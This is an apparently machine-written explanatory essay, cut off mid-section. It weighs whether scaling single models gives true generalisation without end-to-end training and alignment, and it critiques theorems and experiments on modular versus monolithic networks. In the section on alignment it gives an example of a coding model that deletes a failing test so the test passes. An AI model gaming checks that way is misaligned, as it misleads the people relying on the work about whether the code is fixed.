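# Whether scaling large single models yields true generalisation without end-to-end training and alignment

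## What the claim says and how it can be tested

In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on inputs that were not in the training data. For years developers have improved it largely by training bigger neural networks on more data, and researchers disagree about how far this can go. Some hold that no single model, however large, will truly generalise unless its developers train all its parts together and align it with what people want from it. Others think size and broad data are enough. A third group would replace the single model with systems built from separate parts.

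The first of these views combines several claims that have different defenders and different evidence, and no single author appears to defend all of them. Several of the view's terms also have more than one meaning.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that in a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The network learns these detectors during training rather than having them written by hand.

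Training needs a measure of error, the loss. Given n examples, each with an input x and a correct output y, the training procedure tries to make this average small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, and ℓ scores a single answer. The gradient is the list of slopes of L, one for each weight. Each slope shows which way to change that weight slightly to lower the loss, and how much the loss would fall. The procedure moves every weight a small step in that direction, then repeats with new examples. For a language model, the correct output is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred.

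Pretraining is this procedure run on an enormous body of text, often with images or audio as well. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training follows and is smaller. Developers train the model on example answers, or let it produce its own and reward the good ones, judging by human preference or by an automatic check such as the correct result of a sum. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. "Scale" can therefore refer to several things, but the dispute makes most sense if it means the model size, data and computation used in pretraining.

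A monolithic model is one neural network that handles many kinds of task with a shared set of weights. A composed system joins several separately built models through a router, a program or an exchange of messages. Commercial products tend to be composed in at least a weak sense. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

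A mixture of experts has features of both a single model and a modular system. It is one network containing many sub-networks, the experts, and a learned router that sends each token to only a few of them. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for systems of separate agents and count the success of these networks as support, since routing to specialists evidently helps. They also note that a mixture of experts routes within a single pass through the network and that its developers train the router and experts together by gradient, whereas agents have their own weights, can reason over many steps and can call outside tools. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, wants AI divided into modules like the brain's cortex and objects that mixture-of-experts models often remain trained end to end. Joint training seems the better criterion for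 separating the two categories, and it makes a mixture of experts a monolithic model, so its success supports specialisation but not building the parts separately.

### What "end-to-end" can mean

"End-to-end training" most commonly means using gradients from one final loss to adjust every part of a system. For example, a system might use one network to find the number plate in a photograph and another to read the characters. Training is end-to-end if engineers use errors in the final reading to adjust both networks, and staged if they train each network on its own labels.

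By this test an ordinary language model is already trained end to end, or very nearly. Every weight is trained on the same next-token loss, and only the tokenizer, a fixed routine that cuts text into tokens before it reaches the network, is not learned. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) replaces the tokenizer with learned chunking. Its model, H-Net, turns raw bytes into vectors and starts a new chunk where neighbouring vectors point in sufficiently different directions. A smoothing step lets gradients pass through these yes-or-no decisions, so the network learns where to cut while it learns to predict. With two levels of chunking, H-Net matched a conventional model twice its size on downstream tests, and one Chinese test score rose from 59.9 to 66.3. It also coped much better with garbled text. Some of these gains were on unfamiliar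 input, but improving a system that already worked falls far short of showing that it could not generalise before.

"End-to-end" can also refer to when each kind of data enters training. A developer may mix photographs and text from the first training step (early fusion), or finish a language model and attach an image encoder to it later (late fusion). A model can be end-to-end in one sense but not the other, because a developer who attaches the encoder late may still backpropagate gradients through the whole model from then on.

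End-to-end training can also mean training on the final task's outcome. A robot that learns to stack cups by trying and being scored on whether the cups end up stacked is trained this way, while one that copies a person's hand movements moment by moment is not. *Explorative Modeling* (Gladstone, Ji and Du, 2026) uses a related and very strict definition, under which a generative model is end-to-end only if it produces samples in training exactly as it does in use. Language models don't meet this definition, because in pretraining they predict each token from genuine text, while in use they continue from their own earlier output. A mistake can then lead to inputs unlike anything in the training data, and errors compound. Gladstone and colleagues argue that this mismatch harms generalisation. They propose a method in which the model generates several candidates at each training step and learns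 only from the one closest to the real example. On robot-control tasks, this matched established methods with 16 to 256 times fewer steps of computation. That is mainly evidence of efficiency, though they also report that generalisation improves as the number of candidates rises.

Anyone who blames the failures of language models on a lack of end-to-end training has to say which kind they mean. Language models have always been trained end to end in the gradient sense. Pretraining is not end-to-end in the outcome sense, but reinforcement learning in post-training partly is, because the model writes a whole answer and the reward depends on the result.

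### What "alignment" can mean

In AI safety, alignment usually refers to how a model behaves. Bengio and colleagues define it as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. For example, when asked to make a failing test pass, an aligned coding model repairs the program, while a misaligned one may delete the test.

Engineers who join an image encoder to a language model often use "alignment" in a different sense. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) defines representational alignment as the degree of agreement between the internal representations of two systems. One way to measure it is to compare distances. For example, the vectors for cat and dog might be 0.2 apart in one network, dog and lorry 0.8, and cat and lorry 0.9, while the same distances in another network are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. Both networks place cat and dog closest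 together and cat and lorry furthest apart, so the rank correlation is 1 even though the distances differ.

Neither kind of agreement implies the other. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) makes this point about outputs in general: systems with different representations can produce matching outputs, and systems whose representations match early in processing can diverge later. Even if an image encoder fits a language model perfectly, an engineer can't infer from that whether the combined model will delete the test.

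### How new is new?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built a toy world with two operations on strings of letters, which makes the grades of generalisation easy to see. One operation moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA.

Suppose a network is trained to apply "rotate, then shift" to many words. Applying the same two operations to a new word, such as turning APPLE into CCYRN, is in-distribution generalisation. Now suppose the network is trained on rotate-rotate, rotate-shift and shift-rotate, then tested on shift-shift, which should turn APPLE into PLEAP. Success would be compositional generalisation, because its training included both operations but never this combination. If the network is trained only on rotate-rotate, the shift is entirely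 new, and passing the same test would require out-of-distribution generalisation.

Nobody in this dispute denies that large models achieve the easiest grade of generalisation, so "true" generalisation has to mean at least the compositional kind. Some writers require much more.

The grades are harder to tell apart outside toy worlds. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, starts from the problem that web-scale training data leave the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar ill-defined. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that familiarity has to be judged separately for each stage of training. A coding request in an odd format may be ordinary relative to the pretraining data but unfamiliar relative to the post-training data. If the model then fails, it has failed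 to follow an instruction, but it may still have the knowledge. Outsiders cannot check either stage for many commercial models because the companies do not publish the data.

Open training data make a rough check possible. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) tested an image generator trained on 50 million pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. A search of the training captions for prompts such as "a cow jumping over a candlestick" found no match for most of them, but the generator still produced some plausible pictures. The paper rightly calls this evidence preliminary, since a caption search cannot rule out a training photograph that shows a cow and a candlestick but whose caption mentions neither.

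### Three propositions

With the words sorted out, the claim divides into parts that evidence can reach:

- Scale alone is not sufficient for true generalisation.
- Joint training of all the parts is necessary for it.
- Alignment is necessary for it.

A single system that generalises with separately trained parts would refute the claim that joint training is necessary. A system that generalises and has size, joint training and alignment fits the claim, but it fits equally well the view that size alone was responsible. Most leading models have some version of all three, so their record can only partly settle the dispute. The informative cases are systems that lack exactly one of the three.

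Many experiments do not really test whether joint training is necessary. If joint training raised success on unfamiliar tasks from 50 to 60 per cent, that would be a good reason to train jointly. Strictly, it would also be a counterexample to the claim that joint training is necessary, since the separately trained version got half the unfamiliar tasks right. A defender of the claim could reply that 50 per cent is not *true* generalisation, but would then have to set a threshold, preferably before the results come in.

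The proposition about scale has the opposite problem. If a large model fails, a proponent of scale can always argue that a larger one would succeed, so the trend across sizes is better evidence. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data. Models of every size learned accidental habits from the data, such as dropping the customary "Sure, here is the code" whenever a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model followed these patterns most consistently, but a fifty-fold increase in size did not remove them. This is evidence against the view that increasing size fixes this kind of failure, but the comparison does not test whether more varied data would.

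Testing whether generalisation requires alignment means measuring ability separately from intention. If "truly generalises" means "does what people would want in a new situation", then alignment is necessary by definition and no experiment could bear on the matter. Bengio and colleagues describe a failure called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but wrongly applies it to new data. Such a system may remain fully competent, in which case its abilities have generalised without alignment and it is a counterexample to the strict proposition.

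### Who holds what

*Just Ask for Generalization* (Jang, 2021) states the case for scale unusually plainly. It starts from the premise that large amounts of diverse data matter more than clever assumptions built into the model, and infers that how well a model generalises depends on how fast one can feed diverse data to a network big enough to absorb them. Supervised learning, where every example comes with its answer, is very good at this, but reinforcement learning is poor at it because a trainer must run many attempts across many starting situations just to estimate which way to move the weights.

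Jang therefore recommends training a network to imitate many behaviours, good and bad, with labels that describe each, and then asking it for the good one, rather than optimising directly for the desired behaviour. Decision Transformer does roughly this. It learns from game or robot records labelled with the score that followed, and at test time the user supplies a high score as the label. The general recipe is to choose a method that can drive down training loss on huge datasets, train on many tasks related to the target task, and describe the tasks in a form, such as ordinary language, that extends to new ones.

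This position accepts end-to-end training in the gradient sense but rejects it in the outcome sense, so it contradicts only one version of the claim that joint training is necessary. Some of its support was impressionistic. For example, Jang cited a generated picture of a banana performing stand-up comedy and said, with an "I think", that the training data contained no such image. The position's low opinion of reinforcement learning also looks less justified now, given how much recent progress has come from post-training, but its account of why broad pretraining works has held up better.

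Reed and colleagues at DeepMind took a similar line in 2022. In a passage that Liao and colleagues quote, they expected a generally capable agent to come from scaling data, computation and parameters while "continually broadening the training distribution". The last phrase matters. Broadening the data turns tasks that used to be new into familiar ones. A person can therefore believe in scale without believing that networks do well far from their training data, so long as the data eventually cover whatever people need. Zhao and colleagues reach the gloomier half of the same thought. They hold that the distance between training and test data governs success, rather than model size or design, and they offer a bound:

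test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as examples accumulate

B is the largest possible loss, and Δ runs from 0, when training and test data have the same distribution, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Model size does not appear in the formula. But the formula gives only an upper bound on error, and once Δ exceeds one half, that bound is greater than B, so it cannot show that a model must fail on inputs very different from its training data.

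Those who doubt that scale is enough disagree about what is missing. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) accepts that scale is essential but argues that scale alone can neither explain recent progress nor guide future work, partly because further data add less and less new variety. Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun have also voiced doubts. In *Compositional Generative Modeling*, Du and Kaelbling (2024) propose building large systems from small models that each cover a few variables, so that the system can handle a new combination as long as each part of it is familiar to the model that covers it. They admit that somebody must usually specify the structure in advance. Liao and colleagues argue that a single model has to compromise among conflicting tasks, which specialised agents can avoid.

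Wang and colleagues argue that adjusting a network's weights cannot supply a fact that arose after training and appears nowhere in the available data, so the system has to look it up. They think it should use a calculator for exact arithmetic on long numbers. They regard agents that use such tools as complements to better models, and concede that their formal result is true almost by construction. Luthra goes further and counts monolithic, end-to-end training among the causes of brittleness. The supporting experiment found steadier internal features within a language model, which falls well short of showing better performance on new tasks.

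The most sweeping objection is that none of these remedies would help a neural network on its own. Walid Saba makes it in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, an essay on the blog of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. He imagines two agents that must evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). One has explicit rules for addition and multiplication, which hold for every pair of numbers. The other has learned from examples, and Saba likens its memory to a fuzzy look-up table that returns the answer to the training case that looks most similar. Both may answer 21, but only the first can explain its answer and reliably evaluate any other expression. Saba argues that true generalisation requires symbols that stand for *any* number or object, with rules that apply to all of them. He says neural networks lack these, and that neither more scale nor a better training corpus will provide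 them.

The look-up table comparison is the weak point, because it assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether training can produce something that works like a rule inside a network. Saba also predicts that networks will never plan or reason at a high level, citing a sliding-tile puzzle that OpenAI's o1, then new, could not solve. By early 2026, several AI systems had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, according to Bengio and colleagues. A critic could still argue that such problems resemble earlier ones, or that a system with a proof checker or calculator attached has acquired its symbols from outside. The second reply would make the symbolic view a special case of composition, and Saba does end by recommending learned networks as one module among many.

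The positions make different predictions, though not about everything. In the table, "the full claim" means all three propositions together.

| Evidence | Scale and diverse data | The full claim | Composition | Symbolic structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments with known data | Failures shrink as data grow more varied | Failures persist with size alone | Separate parts recombine where one network fails | Networks fail outside their data at any size |
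| Image-and-text models, robots and cars | Any gain from joint training fades with scale | Only jointly trained systems cope with the unfamiliar | Separately built parts do as well or better | Joint training makes no lasting difference |
| One model against a system | One model catches up | A system falls short unless trained together | The system wins, most clearly on new combinations | The system wins if one part is symbolic |
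| Before and after post-training | Post-training brings out abilities already present | True generalisation appears only afterwards | No firm prediction | No real change |
| Leading models on new problems | Steady gains as models and data grow | Unaligned models fail however large | Gains come mainly from tools and cooperating agents | A network without symbolic parts keeps failing |

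## What learning theory says about single models and composed ones

Learning theory studies mathematically how a learner's error depends on its data, its size and the structure of the problem. Advocates of composed systems make some of their boldest claims in this field, including that a team of specialists beats a single model exponentially. Most of the theorems follow from their assumptions, but some of those assumptions already determine which approach wins.

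### Counting combinations

Du and Kaelbling consider four variables that describe a traffic scene: the colour of a car, the weather, the type of road and the car's speed. If each can take K values, there are K⁴ combinations, and learning how likely each one is takes on the order of K⁴ examples. With K = 10, K⁴ is 10,000.

Now suppose that colour is independent of everything else, and so is the weather, while road and speed depend on each other. The distribution then splits into factors:

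p(colour, weather, road, speed) = p(colour) × p(weather) × p(road, speed)

A separate small model can learn each factor, and together they have only 10 + 10 + 100 = 120 probabilities to estimate. They also cover combinations that are missing from the data. If no yellow car appeared in the snow, the composed model still gives yellow cars in snow a sensible probability, because the data contains yellow cars and snow separately.

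All of this requires the variables to actually be independent. Drivers slow down in fog, but this model would put cars at motorway speed as often in thick fog as in sunshine, and more data would not correct it. In the extreme case, where one variable with ten equally likely values completely determines another, treating the two as independent permanently adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the loss. Du and Kaelbling point out that a slightly wrong factorisation can still beat a single model when data are limited, because it rules out so many possibilities, but this advantage should shrink as the data grow.

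The K⁴ figure also applies to a learner that treats every combination as a separate fact. A neural network uses the same weights for all of them and may learn from the data that the factors are independent. Language models factorise by design, since they predict one token at a time, and Du and Kaelbling list this as an existing use of compositional structure. When nobody knows the factors in advance, they propose discovering them by fitting the whole product to the data. This trains every factor at once on a single objective, which is end-to-end training in the gradient sense. So the counting argument supports putting structure into a model much more than it supports building the parts separately.

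### Ten specialists on ten surfaces

Liao and colleagues make a more ambitious argument for systems of agents. They treat an input as a list of D numbers, or a point in D-dimensional space, and assume that the inputs for each of K tasks lie on their own surface in that space. The surface has a much smaller dimension d, the task's intrinsic dimension, just as a crumpled sheet of paper is two-dimensional although it sits in a three-dimensional room. Each task also has its own rule for turning points on its surface into answers.

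They start with a problem they call the Average Trap. A single model minimises a weighted average of the K task losses, and its loss at the best compromise is roughly

L(θ\*) ≈ Σ αₖLₖ(θₖ\*) + Σ (αₖ/2)(θ\* − θₖ\*)ᵀHₖ(θ\* − θₖ\*)

Here θ\* is the single model's best setting of the weights, θₖ\* is the best setting for task k alone, and αₖ is how common the task is. Hₖ is the curvature of the task's loss, meaning how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from θₖ\*. The second sum is the extra loss from using one setting of the weights for every task. For example, suppose a model has one weight θ and two equally common tasks, with losses θ² and (θ − 1)². Two specialists would each reach zero loss, one at θ = 0 and the other at θ = 1. A single model does best at θ = ½, where its average loss is ¼.

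The formula assumes that each task's loss is strictly convex near its optimum, like a bowl with a single lowest point. Suppose the toy model gets a second weight, and uses θ₁ for one task and θ₂ for the other. Setting θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1 then solves both tasks, and the penalty disappears. But changing θ₂ has no effect on the first task's loss, so that loss has a whole line of lowest points instead of one. Assuming strict convexity therefore rules out the obvious way for a large network to avoid compromising between tasks, which is to use different weights for each.

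Liao and colleagues acknowledge that real networks have flat minima, but argue that the trap remains as long as the tasks' gradients conflict. But tasks whose gradients conflict early in training can still share a solution at the end. Their next step also assumes a network big enough to fit every training example. If one setting of the weights does that, it minimises every task's training loss at once, leaving no penalty on the training data. The formula is also a local approximation, most accurate when the tasks' optima are close together, but they apply it to tasks that are very different. Learning one task does sometimes make a network worse at another, but the formula doesn't show that this is inevitable for a large network.

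Then come the error rates. Given N training examples, Liao and colleagues put the errors at about

single model: N^(−1/D)

routed specialists: K(N/K)^(−1/d)

A learner that answers each new question by copying the nearest training example shows where such rates come from. In D dimensions, halving the typical distance to that example takes 2^D times as much data. That is about a million times as much for D = 20, but only 16 times as much if the data lie on a four-dimensional surface.

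With D = 20, d = 4, K = 10 and N = 100 million, and ignoring router mistakes, the single model's error is about 0.40. Each specialist gets 10 million examples and has an error of about 0.018, so the ten errors add up to about 0.18. The specialists' combined error is lower here, but on the same formulas it would be higher than the single model's with fewer than about 1.8 million examples in total.

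Liao and colleagues describe the specialists' error as vanishing "exponentially faster" than the single model's as N grows, but the ratio of the two errors shrinks only as a power of N. In this example, ten times more data multiplies that ratio by 0.63. The data needed to reach a fixed error does grow exponentially, but with dimension. To reach an error of 0.1, the single model would need 10²⁰ examples and the specialists 10⁹.

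The more serious problem is the rate Liao and colleagues use for the single model. It comes from a classical lower bound for learning a function over a full D-dimensional region "in the absence of structural assumptions", but they have already assumed that all the data lie on low-dimensional surfaces. They let only the specialists exploit that structure. If the single model may use the intrinsic dimension too, its error is N^(−1/4), or 0.01, and it now beats the specialists by a factor of eighteen.

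That is too generous in the other direction. If the ten surfaces have nothing in common, each supplies only a tenth of the data, and the single model's error on each task is about 0.018. The specialists' average error is also 0.018, because their 0.18 was a sum over ten tasks.

| Learner | Formula | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, surfaces ignored | N^(−1/D) | 0.40 |
| Specialists, errors summed over tasks | K(N/K)^(−1/d) | 0.18 |
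| Single model, using the surfaces | N^(−1/d) | 0.01 |
| Either one, average error per task | (N/K)^(−1/d) | 0.018 |

On equal terms, then, neither the single model nor the specialists have an advantage. If the tasks share anything, such as a language, the single model should do better, because it learns the shared part from all the data while each specialist has to learn it from a tenth. Liao and colleagues allow for overlap and conclude that the specialists keep an advantage unless the overlap is complete. At complete overlap, however, their own formula gives a ratio of data requirements of K^d, so the specialists in this example need about 10,000 times as much data as the single model.

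### Whether one network can find the surfaces

It is only fair to grant the single model the intrinsic dimension if real networks can exploit it, and a sizeable literature says they can. Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proved that the squared error of one deep network shrinks like

n^(−2β/(2β+d))

apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples and β measures the smoothness of the function it has to learn. The full dimension D affects the constants but not the exponent, and no other method can achieve a better exponent in general. They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of real images. Pictures of handwritten digits with 784 pixels came out at between 13 and 37, depending on the estimator.

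The proof covers the data with small boxes. A small sub-network handles each box, and the full network combines the results. Because most of the space is empty, the number of boxes depends on d, the dimension of the data. This dimension is itself defined by counting boxes, and under that definition a set of surfaces has the dimension of its highest-dimensional member. Ten four-dimensional surfaces together are therefore still four-dimensional, and the theorem covers them as long as they stay apart. If two surfaces crossed and the right answers differed at the crossing, neither a single model nor a router could reliably give the right answer there, because the input would not reveal the task.

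Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, obtained a similar rate for the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. (This is Wenjing Liao, not Junwei Liao, the first author of the paper on agents.) One part of their transformer identifies which patch of the surface an input lies on, while another computes an answer for each patch. The network then multiplies the two and adds up the results, so a single set of weights contains both a router and specialists. They also trained language models with 125 million parameters on three datasets, estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension, and predicted how fast the loss would fall with more data. Their predicted exponents were within 0.02 of the measured ones, but their predictions for larger models were less accurate.

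This ability is not limited to one kind of network or surface. *A Statistical Analysis for Supervised Deep Learning with Exponential Families* (2024) has the same exponent for a broad class of regular sets that includes smooth surfaces. *Adaptive Bayesian Regression on Data with Low Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2024) extends the analysis of a single estimator to several separate surfaces of different dimensions, which is very close to the setting Liao and colleagues describe. Older methods, including kernel methods and Gaussian processes, also adapt in this way, according to *Estimation of a regression function on a manifold* (2021).

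Real data probably lie near a surface rather than exactly on it, and *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* (2021) gives a worse rate for that case, with an effective dimension of roughly d log D. For d = 4 and D = 20 that is about 12, ignoring constants, so the single model would lose much of its gain. But specialists would have to learn from the same data. The results for neural networks also concern the network with the lowest possible training loss, which ordinary training may not find. Still, the exponential advantage depends on assuming that the single model can't benefit from the data's low dimension. In theory it can, and I see no reason in the set-up to assume otherwise.

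Liao and colleagues also derive an ideal number of specialists from a bound of the form

error ≤ KC/N^(1/d) + routing cost

where C is a constant. They label the first term as falling with K, which would give a U-shaped curve with the ideal number at the bottom. As written, it rises with K. So does the routing cost, because a router with more options makes more mistakes, and by their formula that cost is zero at K = 1. The bound is therefore lowest with one specialist, which is to say a single model. A U shape could appear if d fell as K grew, since narrower jobs might have simpler surfaces, but the formula holds d fixed.

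A further theorem extends the argument to any network of agents in which information flows one way. The error is multiplied by C(G), the sum of how strongly each agent's mistakes affect the final answer. In a chain of ten agents that each double the errors they receive, C(G) is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. This chain satisfies the theorem, which requires only that C(G) be finite. The theorem again compares the agents with the same handicapped single model.

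### Many elements in one input

A single model can easily handle separate tasks on separate surfaces, but it has more difficulty when one input combines many elements. A picture of ten objects, each able to vary in four ways, has an intrinsic dimension of forty, and with N = 100 million examples, N^(−1/40) is 0.63. A system that handles each object separately deals with only four dimensions at a time, so the K⁴ argument for composition has merit here.

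Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, proved that an ordinary network can at least represent the solution to such a problem compactly. They study a family of tasks built from M modules, each of which is a matrix of weights. A task selects a few modules and adds them in chosen proportions, and the result is a small network that turns inputs into outputs. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, and 906,192 ways to choose six out of 32. The learner is a plain multilayer network with no router and no separate parts. It receives an input and a description of the task. For any error ε, a network of this kind can perform every task in the family with a number of neurons on the order of

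1/√ε + M

Doubling the number of modules at most roughly doubles the size of the network needed, even though the number of tasks grows much faster. The theorem holds if the modules' weights stay within fixed limits, which is a mild condition. A network therefore doesn't have to be built from modules to solve a modular problem.

But the existence of suitable weights doesn't mean that training will find them. Suppose a network trains on 400 of the 560 selections. It could learn the rule for combining modules or memorise 400 separate tasks, and both would fit the training data. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that gradient descent finds the rule, but they give a plausible reason to expect it. Memorising takes exponentially many neurons as the family grows, while the rule takes few, and training seems to favour simple solutions. In their experiments, large enough networks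 trained on varied enough data did find the rule.

This also requires suitable training data. Redhardt and colleagues show that if the modules fall into two groups that never occur together in training, different task families can match every training example but disagree about tasks that mix the groups. No learner, modular or not, can then tell from the training data which family is right.

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, ask how much data each kind of network needs. In their problem the correct output is a sum of several functions, each of which depends on only b directions of an m-dimensional input. Their modular network has the same form. To make the mathematics tractable they treat a network's output as a linear function of its parameters. In their model, the share of the target that a monolithic network with p parameters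 cannot capture is

(p + 1)^(−Ω^(−m))

where Ω is a constant greater than one. If Ω is 2, a million parameters still leave 98.7 per cent of a ten-dimensional target out of reach. For a modular network b replaces m, and with b = 1 only 0.1 per cent is out of reach. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that the number of examples a modular network needs does not depend on m, at least when the training data outnumber the parameters.

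Much of the contrast comes from assuming that difficulty grows exponentially with the dimension of the input, following earlier work, and that each module sees only the few directions it needs. Finding those directions proved to be the hard part. On a task built from sine waves, an ordinary modular network whose structure matched the problem exactly needed more data than a monolithic one. The modular network could represent the solution, but gradient descent had trouble finding it.

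Boopathy and colleagues added a preliminary step. For each module, they search for the input directions that let the network fit the training data with the smallest weights. Then they train all the modules together on the final task. This method beat both the monolithic network and the ordinary modular one. On a nonlinear version of the sine task, the monolithic network had a test loss of 1.30, the ordinary modular one 0.56 and the improved one 0.39. The method also worked on images that combined classes in ways not seen in training. But the amount of data needed still grew with dimension, and results were worse when they fixed the directions after the preliminary step. I read this as decent evidence for modular structure and, if anything, for training the modules jointly.

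### Frozen experts and a learned gate

Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) directly challenge joint training in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*. They train a separate expert on each of several datasets, freeze the experts, and then train a small gate to decide how much weight each expert gets on each input. They aim for a single gate that handles any mixture of the datasets, including the worst, so that nobody has to guess the right mixture before training.

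They assume that expert k predicts its own dataset with an excess loss of at most εₖ. They also require the combined probabilities of all possible texts to sum to one. Under these conditions they prove that some gate has an excess loss on any mixture of at most

log Σ e^(εₖ) − overlap − diversity

"Overlap" reflects how far the experts duplicate each other, and "diversity" is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different the datasets in the mixture are. For two experts with excess losses of 0.1, datasets with nothing in common, and an equal mixture, the first term is 0.79, the overlap is 0 and the diversity is 0.69. The bound is therefore 0.10, so the gate adds no error beyond the experts' own. For test data from only one of the datasets, the diversity is zero and the bound loosens to 0.79.

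Cortes and colleagues contrast this with a monolithic model, for which diversity appears as a penalty:

average loss on the separate datasets = loss on the mixture + diversity

Both losses here are excess losses. The identity is correct, but it holds for any model, as the paper states. The gated system is also a model whose probabilities sum to one, so it incurs the same penalty. In the example, a perfect gated system and a perfect monolithic model would both have an excess loss of 0 on the mixture and an average of 0.69 on the separate datasets. The claimed advantage comes from comparing the gate's loss on the mixture with the monolithic model's average loss on the separate datasets. For a simple class of convex models, the paper proves that gating and retraining give exactly the same result.

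The gated system did do better in their experiments. It combined three frozen experts of about 1.6 billion parameters each, using a gate with 2.5 million parameters, and had a loss of 4.734 per token. A single network of 4.9 billion parameters trained on all the data had a loss of 4.829. The diversity term can't explain much of that gap, because for three datasets it is at most ln 3, or 1.1, over a whole passage, while a gap of 0.095 per token adds up to 95 over a thousand tokens. More likely, the experts were easier to train. The 4.9-billion-parameter network's loss was also only 0.30 lower than that of a network with about 20 million parameters, which suggests that the large models were far from fully trained.

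Even so, separately trained, frozen parts did better than a jointly trained model of the same size. This is only weak evidence against the need for joint training, because the test texts came from the same kinds of source as the training texts. Cortes and colleagues add that a modular system is not guaranteed to always do better.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Most of the error rates above are averages over inputs like those in training, so they are weak evidence about inputs of a new kind, whichever side they favour. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, arguing that theorists should study language models in what they call the saturation regime, where a model has reached the lowest possible loss on both training and test data. Many different models can reach that minimum, and they may behave quite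 differently on inputs the test data leave out.

Their simplest example is a language whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". Every string satisfies two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule and never occurs in the training or test data, so the test loss doesn't depend on how a model continues it. A model could still satisfy the first rule by adding "bb".

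Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer on this language and gave it prompts of eight letters that broke the second rule. It matched the numbers 43.7 per cent of the time, averaged over 20 runs, whereas an untrained network never did. They then trained two more networks with an added objective, one using helpful examples and the other misleading ones. All three reached the same minimal test loss, but their success on the unfamiliar prompts varied widely.

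This is a good argument that low loss doesn't guarantee true generalisation, so enlarging a model to lower its loss doesn't guarantee it either. It is a weaker argument that scale will fail in practice. The ordinary transformer learned the first rule in nearly half the cases even though its objective didn't reward that, so training must favour some solutions over others, and the example doesn't rule out that larger models or broader data would strengthen this tendency. Low loss also leaves a composed system's answers on unseen cases open, unless its structure determines them. Du and Kaelbling's factorised model determines the answer for unseen combinations, and that answer is right if the variables really are independent.

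The argument also holds when prompts are very rare rather than impossible. Reizinger and colleagues start from an idealised model capable of in-context learning, which means it can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They change only its answers to certain long prompts, swapping the most likely answer with the second most likely. The model loses the ability on those prompts, but they become so rare as they get longer that the change in average loss can be made as small as one likes. If a prompt turns up once in a million texts and the wrong answer adds 5 to the loss there, the average rises by 0.000005.

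Two networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. But because further training acts on the weights, fine-tuning both networks on the same data could make their outputs differ, and one might need far fewer examples than the other to learn a new task.

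## Small experiments in which the training data are fully known

Learning theory shows that a single network can represent a rule for combining parts, but not that training will find the rule. Experiments can test whether it does if the training data are fully known. With pictures from the web, it is hard to be sure that a combination such as a cow and a candlestick is new. Researchers therefore generate the data themselves, usually from an invented world with a few parts and a rule for combining them, so that they can list every combination and withhold some from training.

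Suppose the world contains four colours and four shapes, which make sixteen kinds of object, and a network trains on eight of them:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | seen | seen | new | new |
| Blue | new | seen | seen | new |
| Green | new | new | seen | seen |
| Yellow | seen | new | new | seen |

Every colour and every shape appears in training, so success on new combinations of them is compositional generalisation. The results depend heavily on which combinations the experimenter includes in training.

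### An ordinary network that recombines

Redhardt and colleagues asked whether more data and a bigger network are enough to fill in the gaps. Their world is the family of modular tasks from their theorem. A generator they call a hyperteacher makes each task by adding up to K of the M modules, with a strength between 0.5 and 1 for each:

y = Ω · ReLU(Σ zₖΘₖ x)

Here x is an input of 16 numbers, Θₖ is a module's matrix of weights, zₖ is its strength, and Ω is a final matrix that all tasks share. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a one-number version without Ω, modules A, B and C could have weights of 4, 2 and −6. A task that uses A and B, each at half strength, multiplies a positive input by 3. A task that uses A and C, each at half strength, multiplies it by −1, and ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

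The network that has to learn these tasks is a multilayer perceptron, usually with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. Redhardt and colleagues withheld between 12.5 and 99 per cent of the tasks in most of these experiments and scored the network on them with

R² = 1 − (squared error ÷ variance of the correct answers)

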